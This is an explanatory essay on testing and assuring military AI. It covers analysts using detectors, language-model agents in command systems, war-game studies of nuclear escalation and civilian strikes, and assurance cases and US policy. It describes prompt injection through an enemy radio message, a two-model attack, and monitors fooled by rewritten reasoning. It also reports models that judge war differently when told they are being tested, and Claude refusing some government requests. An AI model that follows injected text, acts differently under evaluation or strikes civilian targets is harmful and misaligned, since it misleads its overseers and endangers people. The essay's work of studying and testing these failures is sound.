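The detector is the same in every row. When an analyst goes from reviewing 30 flags an hour to 80, the analyst and detector together find almost the same number of military vehicles, but the analyst approves strikes on five times as many civilian vehicles. A commander with these figures could limit each analyst to 30 flags an hour, or decide openly that the extra speed is worth the extra deaths. The commander could not make that choice if the maker reported only the detector's error rate, or only that a person approves every strike.

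To find out what the software contributes, testers should compare people using it with people working without it and with the software alone. They should use separate groups of people or measure each person's unaided performance first. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. An army should also be careful about retraining a classifier on labels from analysts who have worked with it for months, since the labels may repeat some of the classifier's errors.

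The test has to continue until someone acts or declines to act. At Kenwood High School, two safety officials and a police sergeant rejected a false gun alert within minutes, and a test that stopped there would have recorded a success. Armed officers came anyway because the principal had not noticed that the alert was cancelled.

Testers can keep planting false targets among the system's flags after it enters service. Airport X-ray machines already insert images of fictional weapons into pictures of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. An army could do the same with its analysts, as long as a separate mechanism makes it impossible for anyone to send a weapon to a planted target. Analysts who know some flags are planted will probably check more carefully. That is a benefit, but it means the share of planted targets they catch indicates their performance only while the planting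 continues.

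## Testing language models and agents

An image classifier returns one of a few labels, so testers can choose images in advance and count the wrong labels. A language model accepts any text and can return any text. The same model might be used to summarise a report and to propose ways to attack a bridge. Testers can't list all its inputs, and many of its tasks have no single right answer.

Two officers who type the same question into a language model may also get different advice, because the model writes partly by chance. It calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely fragments.

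An agent is a language model that has tools, memory and a goal and takes a series of steps by itself. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a programme in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. An agent chooses its tools as it works, so with ten tools and 20 steps there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, not counting what it types into each tool. It may also act on a note it stored last week, so a test it passed before storing the note may no longer apply.

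The Pentagon promised to test Agent Network rigorously. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Ulysse Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence such testing could justify.

### Assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions about the system under test, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

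Three of the assumptions are about specification. Testers assume they can sort a system's behaviour into types and sample each type, that they know what inputs it will receive, and that they know which other systems it will connect to. The first assumption can fail for an agent that recommends which units should do which jobs. One recommendation might move a maintenance unit to another support area, while another removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign one unit, so a tester who samples one case of each type might check only the harmless one and approve both.

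Inputs are hard to specify because an agent chooses which sources to consult, and a language model may treat text it retrieves as an instruction. An enemy could use a sentence in a radio message to tell any agent that reads it to ignore a certain road, and a check on the message's format would not detect the problem.

Three more assumptions are about stability: that repeated trials sample the same process, that test results stay valid until somebody declares a change, and that the system's goal stays fixed. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a naval group's picture of the ships around it. An officer starting a watch inherits the agent's observations mixed with its inferences. If the agent guessed on Monday that a trawler was hostile, an officer on Thursday may read that guess as a sighting. The software hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a new test.

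The seventh assumption is that tests of a system's parts are good predictors of how the whole will behave. A planning agent might assign supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each could return a sound plan, but the plans might assume different timetables or put the same battalion in different places. These conflicts appear only when someone combines the plans. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

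The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system. An agent that reassigns units whenever their status changes will send the most requests for approval when the fighting is heaviest, when the officer has the least time for each. Richard and colleagues don't assess what evidence would show that supervision works, because that requires tests with real operators, such as planting errors among the agent's recommendations.

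*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents make human judgement ineffective in the parts of targeting they take over, because an agent interprets the rules on when it must consult a person and decides when to do so. This is a serious problem if the rule is a written instruction such as "ask an officer before any high-risk step", because the language model then decides what counts as high-risk. It is less serious if a separate program blocks every command to a weapon until an officer enters a code. Even then, the officer could approve a strike because the agent left a school out of its summary.

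### Ten narrower claims

An assurance case is a structured argument for fielding a system. Richard and colleagues list ten claims that such a case could include about an agent's specification, its stability and the combination of its parts.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a stated role and stated conditions | Scenarios sampled from those conditions | An enemy can create conditions that nobody listed |
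| Testers can recognise a bad series of steps even if the final answer looks fine | Step-by-step review of recorded runs | Slow and expensive |
| Software checks dangerous actions against written rules first | A program that blocks forbidden commands | Mission goals rarely translate into exact rules |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs from the same starting memory | A stable average can hide unstable cases |
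| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and altering one memory at a time | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| A correction reaches everything based on the wrong information | Tracing and repairing dependent records | The agent may act before the correction arrives |
| Testers have measured how the combined system differs from its parts | Tests of the whole system in several arrangements | Each added agent multiplies the tests needed |
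| Testers can observe and test messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Agents write the messages during the task, in ordinary language |
| Testers can trace a failure to its source | Planted faults | Checks may pass a message that is well formed but wrong |
| Testers can detect new abilities or goals that emerge from the combination | Monitoring for changes in behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

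Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave. They think more mature methods could support the first four claims in the table. The claim about blocking forbidden commands seems the easiest to support, because the blocking program works whatever the agent's reasons for issuing a command. Reviewing an agent's steps is less reliable if another language model does it. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised such reviewers' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

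Their case against the older methods is mostly an inference from how agents work. They ran no tests on a command system, and classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Experiments on language models in military settings provide more direct evidence, especially about whether repeated trials give the same result.

### Nuclear crises on a deadline

The best-known early experiment is Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now long out of date, so the study is mainly useful for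 its method, which later researchers adapted.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an action and secretly chose one, which could differ from the one it announced. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of its 14 games, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions.

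GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simpler war game, where setting a fixed number of rounds led to war every time with all four models tested. Testers who had tried GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have considered it cautious. Testers should therefore treat a deadline as an operating condition, just as they would treat snow when testing a camera.

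These games don't show that a model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons. The models playing them had only the information in a short scenario, and Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison.

### The same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured consistency directly. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and some of the wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

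All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Most nuclear choices were threats, and every model chose actual nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its responses.

| Model | All five answers agreed | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
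| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

A model can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often. Some of the inconsistency may come from the test itself, because Jensen and colleagues used a fairly high temperature and shuffled the order of the options each time. A lower temperature would make a model repeat its answers more often, but those answers could still be bad.

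Even five runs are too few to reliably find an unusual answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time in response to a prompt, five runs have a one-in-three chance of missing it. By the formula for error-free trials, testers need 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer, and 299 runs if the model gives it only 1 per cent of the time.

Changing the question also changed the models' answers. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Countries have different nuclear policies, so this difference isn't necessarily a bias. A change that depends on language is harder to defend. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead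 of English.

Jensen and colleagues showed that a single run is a poor guide to what a model will recommend next time. They had no correct answers to score the models against and no human baseline, and human experts might also disagree with one another or with their own answers from a month earlier. The study therefore doesn't establish that the models are worse than people.

### Hospitals on the target list

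Wrong choices are easier to identify in experiments on targeting. In Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, six copies of a model each controlled a country in a simulated 14-turn air war. Their options included strikes on a refugee camp and a civilian hospital, both labelled as such. Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in 20 of its 30 simulations, GPT-4o in about ten and Gemini 2.5 in five.

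Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns). Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, about 1.4 per cent of the possible actions, and Gemini averaged 0.90, about 0.4 per cent. Those rates are similar to the launcher detector's false alarm rate, but the detector mistakes a lorry for a launcher, while these models chose targets whose names identified them as civilian.

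Gemini's average implies 27 civilian strikes, all in the same five simulations, so a tester who ran only ten simulations would have about a 16 per cent chance of seeing none. Short simulations could also understate the harm, because the average expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, across the three models, rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

Newer models may do better. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models on how well their decisions complied with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92 per cent, while a Llama model small enough to run on a portable device scored 31 per cent. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. The strongest models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when a mission had several competing objectives. *WARBENCH* also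 found that how often a model refused military requests did not predict how lawfully it acted on the requests it accepted, so testers need to measure both.

### Behaviour that changes during a test

All these results could mislead if models behave differently when tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war in each of 32 scenarios. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times as written and ten times with an added first sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

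That sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The reasons behind the scores seemed to change too. The chance of success had the largest effect on the score for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 of them with it.

This doesn't prove the models were hiding anything, as Chupilkin acknowledges. The sentence mentions human values, so the models may have treated it as an instruction to give those values more weight. Either way, an army that announces its tests like this could approve a model that is more likely to start a war in normal use than in the test. Testers should give the model some cases through the ordinary software, mixed with routine work and with no sign of a test, and compare the results with those from an open test.

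### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Neither side in the main public dispute over these models' reliability has relied on such experiments. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published by Anthropic's chief executive on 26 February 2026, argues that frontier models, the most capable available, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Amodei also wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but Amodei said that the Pentagon had not accepted.

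Anthropic's contracts excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept all lawful uses. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's reasons, which were largely practical. Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic developed a version for national security work but kept its two restrictions. After another disagreement, over a sensitive operation abroad, officials worried that Claude might refuse a lawful task when a commander needed it.

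The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems. In August a federal judge in California ruled one such designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the law's wording too far. The ruling lets the Pentagon stop contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, but does not bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

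The courts were deciding what two procurement laws allow, not whether Claude could safely choose targets. Amodei feared that a model would attack the wrong thing, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse an order. Both are failures of reliability, and a model could be prone to both. Dropping a restriction from a contract might reduce refusals, but it would not make the model better at identifying targets.

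Both fears can be tested, but the public case for each includes little data. Amodei's statement gives no error rates and does not distinguish a weapon that attacks warships in a cleared stretch of sea from one that attacks people in a city. The court record, as PJ Media describes it, lists kinds of request that Claude refused, but calculating a refusal rate would also require the number of requests it received. Testers could estimate that rate by submitting several hundred lawful requests like those commanders make.

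Amodei has the better argument about autonomous weapons, because anyone who wants to field one should have to show that it works, and the published experiments give no reason to assume it would. But Anthropic's position also has a gap, because the same statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses of Claude it supported, and gives no reliability figures for those either. A mistake in an intelligence summary can also lead to a wrongful strike, as an outdated database entry apparently did in Minab.

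### A moratorium until errors are predictable

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy pilot, would go further than Anthropic. Her *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) argues that governments should ban the use of generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon. Generative AI includes language models and other systems that produce text or images. The ban would last until researchers can model and predict hallucinations, which are false statements or details that a model presents as true. Cummings considers the technology inherently unreliable and unsuitable wherever mistakes could kill people.

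A defender of these models could reply that an army can plan around failures it can't predict individually if it knows how often they happen, as it does with artillery. Testers could measure how often a model hallucinates on a narrow task without a theory of why it does, and a separate program could block its most dangerous errors.

This reply works for narrow tasks, such as deciding whether an image shows a launcher, because testers can count a language model's errors as they would any classifier's. But a smaller classifier could be easier to test, so an army may have little reason to use a language model for such tasks. People usually choose a language model because it can handle requests nobody planned for, and an error rate measured on planned requests may not apply to those. Cummings's case for a moratorium is therefore hard to answer when it concerns open-ended control of weapons.

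The proposal is unclear about borderline cases, such as whether a model that only drafts a target list for an officer "directs" a weapon. An invented coordinate on that list could be just as deadly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight instead of a ban. Their rules would apply to any system that needs machine learning to function, poses risks specific to AI, and helps to make or advise on decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person approves each one. These rules would cover the model that drafts the target list, but they would let armies field such systems while researchers are still working out how to test them.

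### Stronger models and longer tasks

The strongest models available at the end of 2026 are newer than any in these experiments. They may well make fewer mistakes, and the difference between the best and worst scores in *WARBENCH* suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. Amodei's statement was about the models of February 2026 and could already be out of date for some tasks.

People also tend to give better models longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently, it has a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without an error. If a better model gets 99.9 per cent of steps right but the task grows to 500 steps, the chance is still 61 per cent. This calculation doesn't include error correction. A stronger agent may correct more of its own mistakes, but testers would have to measure how often it does.

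Several of the problems that Richard and colleagues describe would remain even if models improved. A more capable agent would still have a memory that changes after the test, read messages that an enemy may have written, and depend on other agents' plans. The strongest models run in data centres, so a drone that loses its radio link has to rely on the smaller model it carries.

An army could find out whether Amodei's judgement still holds for a particular task by adding a current frontier model to the comparison between a classifier and trained crews. It would also have to count the language model's refusals and repeat each case to see whether the model's answers change. It would need to rerun the whole test whenever the supplier replaced the model.

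## Making the case for fielding and keeping it valid

A good test programme gives an army error counts for each kind of terrain, reports from people who tried to fool the system, a few proofs, and results from exercises with real crews. None of these settles whether to field the system, so engineers write an assurance case, which links the evidence to the claim that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

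### Claims, evidence and arguments

In the launcher detector example, the claim is that the detector wrongly marks at most 1 per cent of civilian vehicles on a particular front. The evidence is a test in which it marked none of 299. The argument connects the two by assuming that the 299 vehicles were independent of one another, that they resembled the traffic on that front, that the testers labelled them correctly, and that the drones carry the software version that the testers examined. Any of these assumptions could be wrong even if the test report is accurate, and a reader who sees only the claim and the result can't check them.

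Most claims about a whole system are too broad for one test, so engineers break them into narrower claims until a single kind of evidence can support each one, as Richard and colleagues did for agents.

### An interceptor over a depot

Suppose an army wants to protect an ammunition depot from small drones. The depot is a closed site, four kilometres square, and no other aircraft may fly over it. A radar and a camera track any object that flies over the site, and a classifier labels it a drone, a bird or a crewed aircraft. If the label is "drone", the system launches a small interceptor to ram the object, unless a crew member vetoes the launch within ten seconds.

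The top claim is that this system, with trained crews and version 3 of the software, is acceptable for defending this depot against small drones for the next 12 months. The table breaks the claim into six parts.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It stops at least 90% of attacking drones of known types | 29 staged attacks without a miss | The staged drones may differ from the enemy's |
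| It launches at no more than one bird in 1,000 | 2,995 independent recordings of birds without a false alarm | The recordings may all come from one season |
| It does not attack crewed aircraft | Flights by real aircraft with the interceptors disabled, and a monitor that blocks launches at large objects | A paraglider may look small to the radar |
| Wreckage lands inside the fence | A calculation, checked by dropping wrecks | An enemy may interfere with satellite navigation |
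| The crew vetoes wrong launches in time | False targets planted during ordinary shifts | Attention fades on long, quiet shifts |
| An enemy who studies the system cannot easily defeat it (weakest link) | Attempts by a team with a copy of the system | The team may have missed the best method |

The wreckage claim assumes that collisions happen no higher than 200 metres and that the wreckage starts to fall with a horizontal speed of up to 40 metres per second. If nothing slows it, the wreckage takes up to √(2 × 200 / 9.8), or 6.4 seconds, to reach the ground and travels up to about 256 metres horizontally. Navigation errors can add another 50 metres, for a total of about 306 metres. A program that blocks any collision within 350 metres of the fence therefore seems to be enough.

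The top claim fails if any of its parts fails, so an assessor's doubts about the parts add up. If *d*₁ to *d*₆ are the probabilities that each part is false, then

probability that the top claim fails ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₆

An assessor with a 5 per cent doubt about each of the six parts could have a doubt of up to 30 per cent about the whole. The total is guaranteed to stay below 5 per cent only if the doubt per part averages less than about 0.8 per cent. The total also excludes any hazard that isn't on the list, such as interceptors catching fire in storage beside the ammunition.

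The claim about an enemy who studies the system is the weakest because failed attacks by a team of testers don't give an error rate. This weakness also affects the claim about stopping 90 per cent of drones, which covers only known types. The army can't remove the weakness with more trials, but it can limit the consequences by keeping another defence at the depot and letting the approval lapse after a year.

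### AMLAS and the Nimrod

The main published method for writing such a case about machine learning is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York released in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It divides the work into six stages: defining the learned component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it in the larger system. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument.

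At the depot, "does not attack crewed aircraft" would become a requirement on the classifier, such as a limit on how often it mistakes a helicopter a kilometre away for a drone. Engineers would have to show that the training data include enough helicopters at that distance, and verify the model on images its developers had not used. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the case still needs evidence about the crew, the fence and the enemy.

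A common objection is that people who write a case for a system will look for evidence that supports it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made this argument about safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. One of these aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, even though the Nimrod had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case's writers had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades. They had left many hazards unresolved, and a company hired as an independent adviser had approved their work.

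The usual remedy is to have a separate team try to show that the system is unacceptable. At the depot, such a team might ask what happens if the collision breaks the drone's motor but leaves its wings intact. A drone that glides five metres forward for every metre it drops could travel a kilometre from a height of 200 metres and land well outside the fence. The arithmetic in the wreckage calculation was right, but it was based on the assumption that a damaged drone would not glide.

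The Nimrod's outside adviser shows that formal independence isn't enough. The challengers need a copy of the system, the raw test data and a budget that the programme's managers don't control. Their objections should stay in the case until evidence resolves them. An army could also test the challengers by giving them a case with known flaws and counting how many they find.

The objection is a good reason to distrust an assurance case that nobody has challenged. But people can choose favourable test reports just as easily, and a written argument at least gives critics specific steps to dispute.

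### What makes evidence expire

All of the depot's evidence was collected under particular conditions, and some of it stops applying when those conditions change. A well-organised case lets people work out which parts need new tests.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier software | Detection and false alarm rates, crew results | The recordings, which testers can replay through the new version |
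| New camera | The recordings and every rate measured from them | The wreckage calculation |
| Move to a depot on the coast | False alarm rate, distances to the fence | Some of the staged attacks |
| New type of enemy drone | Detection rate, results of the attack team | False alarm rate for birds |
| Less time for the crew to veto | Crew results | Tests of the classifier alone |

New software is often the easiest change to test, because a computer can replay the 2,995 recordings without new flights. A new camera takes more work to test, even if it is sharper, because the old recordings no longer show what the classifier will receive. When the Air Force model fell to 25 per cent accuracy, the sensor was one of the things that had changed.

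A new opponent is the hardest change to deal with, since the army doesn't choose it and may not notice it. In Ukraine, for example, both sides fly drones that pilots steer through an optical fibre. A detector that picks up the radio link between drone and pilot can't find these drones, even if it did well in last year's tests.

Before it fields the system, the army should write down what will trigger a retest, while nobody yet has a reason to call a particular change minor. For the depot, the triggers could include any change to the classifier's parameters, any replaced sensor, a new site or season, and a credible intelligence report of a new drone or tactic. The army should also retest at the end of the 12 months, even if nothing seems to have changed.

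### Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

Some changes show up only in the system's results. Suppose 20 birds a day fly over the depot, or 600 in a 30-day month. At the claimed limit of one false launch per 1,000 birds, the system would attempt an average of 0.6 false launches a month. The army could retest whenever there are three or more in a month. If the errors are independent, a system at the claimed limit would reach that threshold by chance in about 2 per cent of months.

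If the error rate rises tenfold, the rule has a 94 per cent chance of catching the change in the first month. If the rate only triples, the chance is about 27 per cent a month, so it would take nearly four months on average to notice. A lower trigger would catch small changes sooner but cause more needless retests. The count also has to include launches that the crew vetoed, because the classifier still made the error even though the veto prevented the harm.

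Misses are harder to monitor because real attacks may be rare. The army could stage four attacks a month with its own drones and retest the system if it misses two or more. A miss rate of 10 per cent would trigger a retest in about 5 per cent of months, and a miss rate of 50 per cent would trigger one in about 69 per cent.

Crews should report every wrong launch, every veto and every attack the system missed, along with the recording and the software version. Every site that uses the same software should see the reports, because a fault at one site probably exists at the others. Crews will report less if their commanders punish them for what they report.

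Withdrawal also needs a rule written in advance. If an interceptor comes close to a crewed aircraft, or wreckage lands outside the fence, every depot with that version should stop automatic launches the same day and require a person to approve each launch. Engineers can then go back to an earlier version or find the fault. Someone whose career doesn't depend on the programme's success should have the power to order a withdrawal. Withdrawal may leave the depots less well protected, which is another reason to keep a second defence.

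### What American rules require

Much of this is already American policy. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main rule on autonomous weapons. It requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, further testing after changes, and monitoring for changes in the design or surroundings. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Nearly the same changes would make the depot's evidence expire.

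But the directive has large exceptions. The depot's interceptor would probably not need senior approval, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that target objects to defend staffed installations from urgent or massed attacks. The interceptor would still have to go through testing. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for any autonomous weapon if there is an urgent military need.

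The directive gives no error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It also makes one official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any such thresholds.

It also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it is debatable whether it applies to decision-support software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system.

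Officials and legislators of both parties agree that the directive needs work. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, telling a Senate hearing in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating". On 5 June President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The revision was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December.

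Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a gap that the revision could close. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and so avoids the senior review, if an operator has selected a specific group of targets, such as a formation of tanks. If the formation has scattered by the time a drone swarm arrives 20 minutes later, the directive does not settle whether the swarm may search for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. Testers need an answer because recognising a formation and identifying lone tanks among other vehicles are different tasks with different error rates.

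Trump's order also requires national security AI to be reliable and controllable, and requires agencies to test it. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, contracts must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system. The administration wants to stop suppliers from restricting what the military does, but the clause could also help keep evidence valid, since a supplier could not replace a tested model without the military's agreement. The clause also means the military could not rely on the supplier to switch off a faulty model remotely.

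The most detailed rules for testing are in DoDM 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Testers must keep a set of test data separate from the developers' and include examples unlike the training data. They must also evaluate the software together with its users. Each programme must set in advance the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding, and testers must support ways to detect shifts in the data and to return the software to an earlier version or a safer mode.

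This is good guidance for a classifier like the depot's. But the manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the Pentagon did not yet consider its test procedures for them mature. The Pentagon's most detailed instructions for testing AI therefore do not apply to the language models in Maven or the agents planned for Agent Network.

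### Fewer testers

The office that wrote the manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether the armed services have tested their weapons adequately. Six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader), according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth said redundant and non-essential work was slowing the fielding of weapons. The order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

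The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems. Even if all 46 people worked on oversight, each would have nearly four systems to cover. Some of the lost work may have been redundant, but the manual requires scarce skills, such as judging whether test data differ enough from training data. A smaller office that can't hire contractors will find it harder to provide those skills.

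A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), examined the Pentagon's policy on "responsible AI", which rests on six tenets that include testing and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the audit's survey of officials from ten projects, some of which identify targets. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding, and six said their teams had identified risks in using it in operations.

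The ten projects are a small part of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon reported in February, and GAO did not choose them at random, so the results can't be generalized to the rest. Some projects were also at an early stage. The tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, and a project can test its software well without citing them. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because evidence can go out of date without anyone noticing if nobody is responsible for checking it.

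The audit also found that 29 of 64 planned efforts to put the policy into practice were unfinished in April 2026, four years after the plan appeared. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. A council meant to share lessons between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

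Congress may write the directive's review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill with this provision that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a central record of failures and near misses. It would give the testing office more to do, although the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would pass.

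### Changing the human role

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

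A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be true now even if the doctrine describes a later stage. But in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, another official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. That is misleading, because the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how to approve weapons that select targets without further human intervention.

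The move that the doctrine describes, from approving each strike to supervising with only the power to interrupt, would trigger retesting even if the software stayed the same. An analyst who has to approve each strike can prevent a mistake by doing nothing, but a supervisor who can only interrupt has to notice the mistake and react in time. Results from tests where an analyst approves each strike therefore don't show how many errors a crew would catch if it could only interrupt.

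### When waiting costs lives

The Pentagon's case for faster approval is clearest for defences against drones. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth told approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk, and in November he issued a corrected version of a related memo. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The implication is that people may die while a working defence waits for approval, though Hegseth refers only to risk and gives no number of deaths.

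That can certainly be true. Let *L* be the number of lives that a system would save each month, and *H* the number that its own mistakes would cost. Then

lives lost through a delay of *m* months = *m* × (*L* − *H*)

Suppose drones kill people at a base in a war zone, and an interceptor would save one life a month on average but kill 0.1 people a month by mistake. A six-month delay would then lead to 5.4 more deaths on average. At a base where drones only take photographs, *L* is close to zero, and the same delay would prevent about 0.6 deaths. Much of the concern behind the memo is about drones that fly over American bases and may be spying, and the argument that fielding sooner saves lives is weaker there than in the Persian Gulf. The army also needs tests to estimate *H*, so it can't use the formula to show that testing is unnecessary.

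Several of the new rules are sensible. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the Pentagon's announcement, which allows temporary or conditional approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. The depot could then field the interceptor early but require a person to approve each launch until the remaining tests are complete. Reusing another service's test results also saves time, if the operating conditions match.

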